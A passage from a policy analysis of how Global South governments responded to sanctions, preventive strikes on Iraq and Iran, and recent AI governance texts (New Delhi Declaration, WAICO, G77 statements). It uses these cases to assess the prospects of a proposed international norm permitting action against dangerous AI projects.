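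By 2010 that support had weakened. In May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to agree to send part of its uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The Council's Western members thought the deal inadequate and went ahead with tougher sanctions three weeks later. Brazil and Turkey voted against them and Lebanon abstained, but Gabon, Mexico, Nigeria and Uganda voted in favour. Brazil objected mainly that the Council had given up on diplomacy just as it began to work, and made a similar complaint about Libya a year later.

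Sanctions that one country or bloc imposes without Security Council approval are far less popular. On 24 November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 123 to 15, with 39 abstentions, to adopt a text from the Group of 77 and China condemning economic coercion of developing countries, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025).

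Nearly all the votes in favour came from the Global South. India, Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya all supported the text, and so did Singapore and the Philippines, which had backed resolution 1540. The United States, Britain, Israel and others voted against it, and Argentina and Paraguay were the only Latin American countries to do so. Bolivia and Turkey abstained, as did most of the European Union. Ecuador and El Salvador, which voted on another resolution that day, recorded no vote on this one.

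A government risks very little by casting a vote like this. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt voted in favour, though in 2017 they had cut off trade and transport links with Qatar to force it to change its policies. West African governments that voted in favour had imposed sanctions on Niger two years before the vote. Their objection is therefore partly to who does the coercing. It also reflects real costs, because American sanctions often punish companies in third countries. India stopped buying Iranian oil in 2019 under threat of such sanctions, although the Security Council had not asked it to.

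The Assembly has adopted texts on this subject for decades, typically targeting measures that no UN body has authorised. Denying AI chips to countries outside a treaty, as MIRI recommends, would be such a measure unless the Security Council approved it.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear bombs. Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted IAEA inspectors, whereas Israel had never joined the treaty.

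Twelve days later the Security Council condemned the attack in *Resolution 487 (1981)* as a "clear violation of the Charter". It also affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and asked Israel to open its own facilities to inspection. *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)* records fifteen votes in favour, including those of Mexico, Niger, Panama, the Philippines, Tunisia and Uganda. The United States also voted for the text, after making sure that it contained no sanctions, so Israel faced little penalty for the strike.

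The Council preferred the IAEA's judgment to Israel's because the agency had found no violation. The agency looked much less reliable after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had never visited. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked Israel for the 1981 strike. Historians still argue over whether the strike delayed Iraq's bomb or drove Saddam Hussein to pursue one in secret with far more money. The Non-Aligned Movement still regularly declares that peaceful nuclear facilities are inviolable.

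Governments reacted very differently when Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. North Korea protested, but Arab governments said almost nothing and the Security Council did not condemn the strike. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and bulldozed the site, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely had been one. This is the best example of developing countries tolerating a preventive strike. But Israel claimed no right to strike at the time and did not admit responsibility until 2018, so other governments had no claim to accept or reject. Arab rulers' dislike of Syria's government also partly explains the silence.

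### Iraq, 2003

The worst failure also happened in Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final chance to disarm, and inspectors returned after four years away. On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons and was trying to revive its nuclear programme. The laboratory claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany who later admitted lying. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic and that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

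The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a second resolution to clear the way for war with Iraq. They needed the votes of six undecided members, all developing countries: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. These countries came under heavy pressure. Chile was waiting for a trade agreement with the United States, and a leaked memo showed that American intelligence was stepping up its eavesdropping on several of the delegations. The sponsors still did not get the nine votes they needed. They blamed a threatened French veto and withdrew the draft on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles years earlier and had not rebuilt its nuclear programme.

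The damage to trust was visible in the debate on resolution 1540, a year after the invasion. Cuba's delegate complained that American officials had accused his country of research on biological weapons "without presenting the slightest evidence". Iran's delegate said recent events had shown that the monitoring of such rules could not be left to "the subjective interpretation of individual States".

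South Africa's Kumalo told the Council that smugglers would hide behind front companies, so information about who was really buying mattered more than lists of forbidden goods. He said governments could get that information only by sharing intelligence. Singapore's ambassador praised a tip-off that had led Thai police to a man selling radioactive caesium. These governments were still willing to act on intelligence after Iraq, if they could see it. The MIRI drafts do not require a state to share its evidence before it strikes.

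The IAEA was making periodic visits to Iraq before the 1981 attack, and inspectors worked there until two days before the 2003 invasion. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2025 also hit facilities under IAEA inspection. These cases give a government little reason to expect that opening its data centres to foreign inspectors would make an attack less likely.

### The ban that developing countries wrote

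Developing countries have supported a much stricter nuclear rule than the NPT. On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. Most of the votes in favour came from Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and the Pacific, though Austria and Ireland helped lead the campaign. The treaty forbids all parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for existing nuclear powers. A nuclear power may join if it agrees to a timetable for destroying its arsenal.

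No nuclear-armed state took part in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), not even India and Pakistan, which have complained that the existing non-proliferation rules are discriminatory. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has not removed any warheads. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) cites nine decisions by consensus and a tally of 101 states at the treaty's first review conference.

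The vote is good evidence that many developing countries will support tight limits that apply equally to every country. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a sacrifice, because nearly all of them had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT. A ban on superintelligence might appeal to them for similar reasons, since it would also bind the United States and China, and few of them expect to build one themselves.

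The 2017 treaty does not support the enforcement part of an AI intervention norm, because it has no clause on sanctions or force. Parties that disagree about whether a party has broken the rules must settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a meeting of all the parties may help by offering its good offices.

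## The strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, both times citing its nuclear programme as a reason. This is the closest recent case to what an AI intervention norm would permit, because the attackers said they were stopping a dangerous technology before it could do harm. Iran belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement and, since 2024, to BRICS, so other developing countries had to decide what to say about the bombing of one of their own.

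### June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found, by 19 votes to three with eleven abstentions, that Iran was breaching its inspection agreement. Brazil, Egypt and India, which had all voted to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006, abstained. The next morning Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites and killed commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

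The evidence showed that Iran could move quickly towards a bomb, but not that it had decided to build one. Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent enrichment, close to weapons grade and enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. It had no convincing civilian use for that much. The American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. During the war the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Israel claimed to have secret intelligence of such work but published little of it.

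In 2004, Annan's panel wanted evidence of both capability and intent, but Iran's accusers could publicly show only capability. Anyone accusing an AI project would face a similar difficulty, because satellite images and chip sales can reveal a large data centre but not how the system inside it will behave.

The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. American allies mostly avoided judging that claim. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes the British statement to the Council, in which Britain said the American action alleviated a threat, noted that it had taken no part, and did not address whether the action was legal.

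Some developing countries were nearly as careful. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Iraq condemned the American strikes, while Saudi Arabia, which had condemned Israel's, expressed only "deep concern". Pakistan condemned the American strikes a day after nominating Donald Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize. When the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a mainly Asian security bloc, issued a statement condemning Israel, India did not join it. On 1 September, after Trump had imposed 50 per cent tariffs on many Indian goods, India signed the organisation's summit declaration, which condemned both Israel and the United States by name.

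The strikes damaged the plants but left the nuclear dispute unsettled. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. In September, after Britain, France and Germany moved to restore the old UN sanctions on Iran, the Security Council voted on whether to keep them lifted. Algeria and Pakistan voted in favor, with China and Russia. Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia were among the nine members that voted against, and the sanctions returned. Only three months after the bombing, three developing countries had publicly supported restoring sanctions that the Council had originally imposed.

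### The seizure of Venezuela's president

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The United States called this a law enforcement operation. The raid came eight weeks before the second attack on Iran and affected how other governments saw that attack, although no dangerous technology was at issue in Venezuela.

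Latin American governments were divided over the raid, despite their long support for non-intervention. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay joined Spain in a statement rejecting the operation, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, celebrated it and Ecuador's government welcomed it. The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States could not agree on a common position. Maduro had few allies after claiming victory in a 2024 election that independent observers believed he had lost. Right-wing governments welcomed his removal but said little about the method, so their reaction is poor evidence that they would accept such raids as a general rule.

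In a Security Council debate on the Middle East war, Cuba's delegate warned that the doctrine of imposing peace through force also endangered Latin America and the Caribbean, according to UN transcripts. The German broadcaster DW noted that the legal argument in South-East Asia over Iran followed a similar one over Venezuela.

### The war that began in February 2026

The second attack on Iran began on 28 February, during nuclear talks. Hours earlier, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, had announced that a breakthrough was near, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Statement on the Recent Developments in the Middle East* (2026). The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. By 2 March the Iranian Red Crescent had counted at least 555 dead, more than 165 of them at a girls' elementary school. Iran retaliated against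 American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and then hit civilian targets, including Dubai's airport.

*Active, Articulated Silence* (Sedehi, 2026) puts the main fighting at 39 days. A ceasefire followed in April, then a naval blockade of all Iranian ports, and later a memorandum of understanding. But by mid-September the United States and Iran were striking each other again, after a pause that lasted much of August (Singh (2026), in *BRICS adopts joint declaration, urges 'maximum restraint' in Mideast*).

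The American reasons for the war kept changing. In June 2025 Trump announced that the bombing had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants, but eight months later the United States again gave the nuclear programme as a reason to attack. The other official aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, its missile factories and its navy. Israel's defence minister called the attack "preemptive". In early March the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Israel had been about to strike, that Iran would have retaliated against American forces in response, and that the United States had therefore moved first.

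By 21 April the American legal case had changed. As set out in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), it held that the war was the latest round of an armed conflict already under way, and that the United States was fighting at Israel's request as well as in its own defence. An attacker in an ongoing conflict does not need to show that a new attack is imminent. The article on Völkerrechtsblog (2026), a German international law site, replies that Iran had not attacked the United States since June 2025 and was negotiating. This reply is persuasive, because the American theory would let a government that has once bombed a country do so again for years without fresh justification.

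The aims of the strikes also grew. In June 2025 the United States bombed three nuclear sites. In 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's head of state, Khamenei. *World reactions to U.S. and Israeli strikes on Iran* (L'Orient Today, 2026) reports that they also called on Iranians to take power into their own hands. Russia's foreign ministry accused them of "hiding behind" the nuclear issue to change the regime (The Republic). Russia has little credibility on aggression, but the killing of Khamenei made the charge easy for others to believe.

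Article XII of the MIRI drafts forbids using a Protective Action as a pretext for regime change. Iran shows why that rule would be hard to keep. A government that survives a strike can rebuild, and an attacker who expects it to rebuild has a reason to try to overthrow it. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes as a precedent for their agreement, but they published it before those strikes led to a wider war.

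### Who condemned it

Newspaper reports gave the impression of broad opposition. The Guardian's *Imperialist undertones* reported that much of the Global South condemned the war as illegal. China called it unacceptable to "blatantly kill the leader of a sovereign state", and South Africa questioned the "pre-emptive" justification. MIRI's drafters also use "pre-emptive" for the strikes in their draft. Many governments complained that the attackers had not given the nuclear talks a chance. Brazil had made similar complaints about Iran in 2010 and Libya in 2011. *Global South decries US-Israeli strikes on Iran* also names Pakistan and Brazil as critics, and reports that Turkey blamed Israel for instigating the war.

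A wider count of governments looks different. The online overview *Reactions to the 2026 Iran war* concludes that most countries took no definite side and simply called for peace. It describes the following regional pattern:

| Region | Main reaction |
|---|---|
| Africa | Most governments did not react |
| Asia | Many condemned the American and Israeli attacks or called for peace |
| Middle East | Most criticised Iran's attacks |
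| The Americas | Mixed |
| Europe | Most condemned Iran's attacks, condemned both sides, or called for peace |
| Oceania | Most supported the American and Israeli strikes |

Both descriptions can be right, because the loudest critics were large states with some independence from Washington, while smaller states had other worries. The Fudan Development Institute's *Implications of the U.S.-Israel Coalition Forces' Military Action in Iraq*, which is about Iran despite its title, found that Latin America split into supporters, critics and neutrals, and that sub-Saharan African governments made few strong statements even as oil prices and shipping delays hurt their economies. Gulf governments that had wanted to avoid the war became more dependent on American protection.

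*UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (PassBlue, 2026) reports that most of the Council's fifteen members did not explicitly condemn the United States and Israel at its emergency session on 28 February. Seven of the fifteen, not counting China, were developing countries. On 11 March the Council condemned Iran for its attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan. Thirteen members voted in favour, including all seven developing countries, and China and Russia abstained. More than 130 states sponsored the resolution, which did not condemn the US-Israeli attack that had started the war.

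The Global Centre calls this a pattern of double standards, and the Council's record supports that. But the developing countries that supported the resolution were not being inconsistent about sovereignty, because the Gulf states had not attacked Iran with their own forces and missiles had landed on their cities. Supporting the Gulf states was also much easier politically, since condemning Iran did not antagonize the United States.

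Public opinion was harsher on the attackers than the Council was. In March the research firm GeoPoll surveyed people in Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent blamed Israel for the war and 29 per cent blamed the United States (*What Citizens Across the Global South Really Think About the Iran–Israel–U.S. Conflict*, 2026). Every respondent had heard of the conflict, which suggests the sample leaned towards well-connected people.

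### Why BRICS stopped condemning

On 24 June 2025, BRICS members declared that the strikes on Iran since 13 June "constitute a violation of international law" and of the UN Charter (BRICS, 2025). They also expressed serious concern over attacks on peaceful nuclear installations. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July, the leaders moved from "grave concern" to condemnation. Morning Star's *Brics nations condemn attacks on Iran* (2025) noted that they still named neither the United States nor Israel. The Brazilian hosts' summary on the official BRICS site named Israel but not the United States.

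A year later BRICS could not issue a joint statement about a much larger attack. Its deputy foreign ministers failed to agree on a text when they met on 24 April 2026, and so did its foreign ministers in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May. BRICS decides by consensus, so one member can block any text. The Wire (2026) reports that Iran wanted the ministers to name the United States and Israel for starting the war, while the United Arab Emirates wanted them to condemn Iran explicitly. India, as chair, published its own statement, which recorded "differing views among some members" and blamed no one.

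Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the Emirates of letting the attackers use its bases and airspace, and said Iran had hit only American installations there. The Global Centre's account of the strikes on Dubai's airport contradicts his claim about the targets. The Emirati minister portrayed Iran as the aggressor. India was not neutral either. Prime Minister Narendra Modi flew to Abu Dhabi on the day the meeting ended, condemned the attacks on the Emirates without naming Iran, and signed a defence agreement. A brief by ISAS (2026), a South Asia institute in Singapore, described the episode as a reminder that BRICS is not a cohesive bloc.

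The leaders did reach a joint declaration in New Delhi on 12 September, after Indian diplomats had negotiated until four that morning (Pandey (2026), in *BRICS Delhi Consensus Big Win for India; Slams Pahalgam Terror Hit*). To get agreement, they left out any finding of illegality like the one they had made the year before. In the key paragraph, which Dowerah (2026) quotes in *Maximum Restraint*, the leaders express "deep concern" over the escalation, recall their "respective national positions", and call for restraint and respect for sovereignty.

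The leaders kept one part of the 2025 position. *BRICS Leaders Raise Concern Over Attacks On Civilian, Nuclear Facilities* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that they expressed serious concern over "deliberate attacks" on civilian infrastructure and on peaceful nuclear facilities under full IAEA safeguards. This wording implicitly criticised the United States and Israel, but it also covered Iran's attacks on the Gulf, which probably made it acceptable to both camps. Iran's president and Abu Dhabi's crown prince also met during the summit and agreed to move past their quarrel.

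The Emirates joined the 2025 statements, when Iran's missiles were landing on Israel and an American base in Qatar, but withheld its agreement in 2026, when they were landing on the Emirates. Its position changed because it had been hit, not because it had come to think strikes like those on Iran were lawful. Any attack on a well-armed country could have the same effect, because the target's retaliation turns some of its neighbours against it and leaves them unwilling to speak up for it. An attack on an AI project in a weaker country would probably not cause this kind of split.

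In May, the BRICS foreign ministers could not agree about the war, but they easily agreed to condemn economic sanctions that the Security Council had not authorised, including those that penalise third countries. They also complained about measures that distort trade. Iran and the Emirates both accepted this language even though they were practically at war. The ministers were united against the export controls and sanctions that proponents of an AI norm often treat as the mild option that other governments will tolerate.

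### What silence can count for

Governments may have had various motives for saying nothing. An AP report carried by PBS noted that many countries avoided comment on the first strikes but condemned Iran's retaliation, "perhaps mindful" of Trump. Joseph Liow, a political scientist in Singapore, told DW that South-East Asian governments had made predictable statements that expressed no concern about American disregard for international law. He might have expected more, since governments in dispute with China over the South China Sea depend on that law. Sedehi treats silence as a form of speech in an article on the European Union. That reading suits EU members, which have the means to speak and often do so about Ukraine, better than it suits a small African state with few diplomats and a fuel shortage.

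In Just Security, the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen accept that lawyers generally regard the war as illegal, but they take the mild or supportive reactions of many states as a sign that the rule itself may be shifting. They describe two possible replacements. Under one, an illegal war can still be legitimate, as many people thought NATO's war over Kosovo was. Under the other, a state whose existence is at stake has a right of self-preservation that the ordinary rules cannot override.

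A right of self-preservation would suit advocates of an AI intervention norm because they believe that superintelligence threatens every state's existence. It would also remove most of the safeguards that developing countries have demanded since 2001, because each state would decide when its own survival was in danger and no one could overrule it in time.

Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to Shany and Cohen, objects that the mild responses came from certain Western governments, and that most UN members still want the ban on force. The reply is right about the Global South governments that spoke. Hardly any of the large ones endorsed the war, and many called it illegal. Its argument is weaker for the governments that did not speak, since nobody can tell from their silence what they want.

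Under the UN's conclusions on customary law, a state's silence can count as acceptance if the state could have reacted and the situation called for it. A war that raised fuel prices everywhere surely called for a reaction. But a silent government can only have accepted what the attacker claimed, and the United States claimed collective self-defence in a conflict already under way, not a general right to destroy dangerous technology. So even if the silence counts as acceptance, it gives little support to a right to bomb a data centre because of what it might produce.

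Silence does show how much a government will risk to defend the rule against force. Many governments that vote for sovereignty at the General Assembly every year did not defend it in February 2026, when doing so might have put a trade deal or American protection at risk. The same caution could make a strike against AI development easier to carry out. If the United States destroyed an AI laboratory in a country without allies, most governments would probably say little, and it would be hard to tell which of them accepted the strike and which were afraid to object.

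### Did R2P open the way to this war?

Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, and Trump had threatened to intervene on their behalf, so some commentators asked whether R2P had helped make the war possible. An essay in The New York Times suggested that it had. The philosopher Peter Singer and Savita Pawnday, who directs the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, disagreed in Project Syndicate's *The Responsibility to Protect and the War Against Iran* (2026).

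They make three main points. First, the American government justified the strikes as self-defence, never as a way to stop atrocities. Second, R2P covers four crimes, requires Security Council authorisation for force, and creates no new exception to the Charter. Third, the problem since Libya has been too little action against atrocities in places such as Gaza, Sudan and Myanmar, so it makes little sense to blame R2P for encouraging too much intervention.

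The second point is correct as law. Just Security had explained earlier that R2P gives states no legal basis for force beyond self-defence and Security Council authorisation. The first point is mostly correct, but it leaves out Trump's threat in January and the calls on Iranians to take power, which used the language of rescue without mentioning R2P. Singer and Pawnday also rely on the criteria for force that Gareth Evans has always wanted, such as right intention and last resort, which governments dropped in 2005.

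Others used R2P to defend the war. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argued that the killing of protesters clearly met the threshold for R2P, and that only great-power politics stopped the Council from enforcing it. Duck of Minerva's *Iran and the shadow of the Kosovo intervention* considers whether supporting the Kosovo bombing, which its writer cheered as a schoolboy, requires accepting this war too. If a blocked Council justified acting over Kosovo, the same reasoning seems to apply to Iran, where Russia would always have blocked action. The writer rejects the comparison because Kosovo was more than a sudden, unilateral bombing campaign.

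Singer and Pawnday have the stronger argument about causes, since the United States would almost certainly have attacked even if R2P had never existed. But the episode is discouraging for anyone drafting a new norm of intervention. R2P is narrow and its text excludes this kind of war, yet people still invoked it to defend the war and blamed it for making the war possible. Egypt's ambassador predicted in 2005 that R2P would let the strong judge the weak. An essay published by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect comes close to conceding this about the war itself, arguing that the attackers acted because Iran was weak rather than strong.

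### Attacks on data centres

Iran's retaliation also hit commercial data centres in the Gulf, the kind of building an AI intervention norm would make a target. Stauffacher (2026) writes in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, that the attackers justified these strikes by saying the computers supported one side's military operations. The resulting outages spread through banking, payments, transport and logistics in neighbouring states that had no role in the war.

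Stauffacher dates these strikes to the "June 2026 hostilities", which is doubtful. Amazon reported in early March that drones had hit two of its data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. By June the April ceasefire was two months old. Late that month India's national security adviser welcomed a truce between the two countries and the return of shipping to the Strait of Hormuz, according to Africanews' *BRICS security meeting concludes in New Delhi amid global uncertainty* (2026). There may also have been a later attack, but the strikes that caused the well-known outages probably took place in March.

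These data centres became targets because their owners rent computing power to armies as well as to banks, shops and ministries, not because anyone wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe. Under the laws of war, a civilian building becomes a legitimate target if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. Almost any large data centre could be suspected of meeting that test, because outsiders cannot see whose work is running inside.

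A strike on an AI project could do similar damage if the project shared a site with ordinary cloud services. Under Article XII, parties should limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", but the article doesn't mention people in other countries whose bank or hospital depends on the same machines. Many developing countries keep government and financial records on computers they neither own nor host, so they could suffer from a strike on a distant country without having been consulted about it.

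Stauffacher concludes that countries should spread their computing across national and regional sites to protect civilians from "other people's wars". MIRI's agreement would instead concentrate AI chips in monitored sites where inspectors can count them. The loss of service at Gulf banks in 2026 gives governments that saw it a practical reason to refuse the agreement, whatever they think about superintelligence.

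## What developing countries ask for on AI

In official texts, developing countries mostly ask for more AI. They want computing power, training, money and a say in the rules, and they want each government to keep control of AI on its own territory. They say little about the catastrophe that advocates of an intervention norm fear. Their main joint texts of 2025 and 2026 contain no proposal to punish a country for the AI it builds.

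### The first Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue's first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

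António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, put safety first among his four priorities. According to the UN text of his speech, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" (the most capable ones) and for shared methods of evaluating and verifying risks.

Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). It asked for permanent programmes to build skills and institutions, voluntary financing, technology transfer, and fair access to data and digital infrastructure. It wanted governments to stay at the centre, with "full respect for national sovereignty" and room to set their own policies. The group endorsed safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight and accountability, but insisted that these principles come with concrete help. It did not mention losing control of an AI system,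 or what should happen to a country that broke a rule.

The South Centre is a research body that developing countries run from Geneva. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls on governments to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, set up a Global Fund on AI, and make technology transfer mandatory. It also calls for developing countries to help set "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". That is about as close as it comes to the subject of dangerous AI, and it asks for no compulsory limits on what anyone builds.

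A joint statement by the Group of 77 includes only what no member objects to, so its omission of extreme risk doesn't prove that no member worries about it. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, which acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But Britain hosted the summit and chose its theme, and extreme risk has tended to be left out when developing countries take the lead.

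Catastrophic harm also dropped out of the conclusions in Geneva. The UN's own coverage, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori, 2026), had opened by asking whether AI could benefit everyone without such harm. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs then found emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, gaps in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Support for firmer limits was easier to find among researchers and campaigners. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* summarises one gathering where participants pressed for agreed red lines, duties on developers to keep their systems controllable, and safety institutions that do not concentrate expertise in the West.

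### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley and renamed it the AI Impact Summit. Ninety states, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the resulting New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The endorsers include the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, despite the deep disagreements among them.

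They could agree because the declaration requires nothing of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The endorsers promise to respect national sovereignty and recognise the importance of affordable access to AI resources. On safety, they mention security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration does not mention catastrophic risk, although India, which hosted the summit, had acknowledged it at Bletchley.

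The American delegation said openly why a weak text suited it. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, according to ThePrint. He objected to "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control". MIRI's draft agreement would require the United States to help run such a system.

### Shanghai

China has gone further by founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Guterres attended, and Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Kazakhstan and Russia sent ministers or senior officials.

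Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement's purposes include making AI available to all, narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, and collectively addressing "AI risks, challenges and impacts". Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI. Its tasks are to match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, build skills, align national strategies and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. Magliveras describes no power to inspect a laboratory, restrict a training run or penalise a member. A country can leave by giving a year's notice and paying what it owes, whereas under the MIRI drafts it would have to give up its large chip clusters first.

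The voting rules also differ from MIRI's. A council of all members decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so under the rules the smaller members could outvote China. China's influence would come from hosting the organisation, proposing it and probably paying for much of it. The agreement also allows donations from companies and individuals if the council approves them.

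The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras points out that two members could then make a quorum. China was the first to approve it, in November, and it has 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists most of the July signatories, which included Brazil, Cuba, Ethiopia, Kenya, Malaysia, Senegal, South Africa and Venezuela. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Thirteen of the named signatories are African.

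India did not join WAICO but belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chips and supply chains that also includes Argentina, Chile, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan joined both. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, called the two groups "not necessarily at odds". Most smaller governments probably hope he is right, since choosing one would mean giving up suppliers in the other. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South" and offered 5,000 training places over five years. That is about 26 places a year for each of the 38 founding members, if China divides them equally among those members alone.

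### BRICS and the African Union

BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI at their Rio summit in July 2025. In it, they called for global governance of AI to "operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter", respect sovereignty and serve the needs of the Global South. They also supported open-source AI and the worldwide sharing of knowledge (Cardoso 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). The statement's guidelines apply only outside the military domain (Moyo 2025). BRICS ministers reaffirmed them in 2026 (The Mainstream, *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*).

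Because the BRICS position puts national regulation first, outsiders who want to stop a project that is legal in its host country would have to rely on the UN Charter, and therefore on the Security Council.

African governments adopted a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy through the African Union in 2024. It aims to use AI for the continent's development, and its concerns are mostly immediate, such as discrimination, misuse of data and lost jobs. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, reads the strategy together with the Union's convention on cyber security and its data policy, and sees it as a way for African states to settle shared priorities before the last stage of a global negotiation. They did much the same in 2005, when they took an agreed position on the use of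 force to the UN summit. If governments ever negotiate an AI norm, the African position will probably start from these texts, none of which concerns superintelligence.

| Text | Sovereignty | Access | Extreme risk | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy, 2024 | African priorities and control of data | Skills, data, infrastructure | Mostly nearer harms | None |
| BRICS leaders, July 2025 | National regulation and the UN Charter | Open source, shared knowledge | "Potential risks" in general | Left to national regulators |
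| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Respect for sovereignty and national laws | Affordable AI resources | Nothing beyond security in general | Voluntary measures only |
| Group of 77 and China, July 2026 | Respect for sovereignty and policy space | Finance, technology transfer, infrastructure | Nothing | Nothing |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Purposes of the UN Charter | Skills, open source, matching of suppliers and users | "AI risks" in general | No inspections or penalties |

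### How many countries take part

In September 2024 an advisory body appointed by UN Secretary-General Guterres found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Most of the 118 were in the Global South, as Stauffacher notes, and only seven countries, all developed, belonged to every initiative. The initiatives included the Bletchley Declaration and the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

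That number is now out of date. The New Delhi Declaration has 90 state endorsers, and 18 of the 37 states publicly named as signatories in Shanghai are not among them, so 108 states have joined at least one of the two. At most 85 of the UN's 193 members have joined neither, and some of those, such as Argentina, Nigeria and Turkey, had joined earlier initiatives. The number taking part in none of these initiatives has therefore fallen by more than a quarter in two years. Any UN member can also attend the Global Dialogue.

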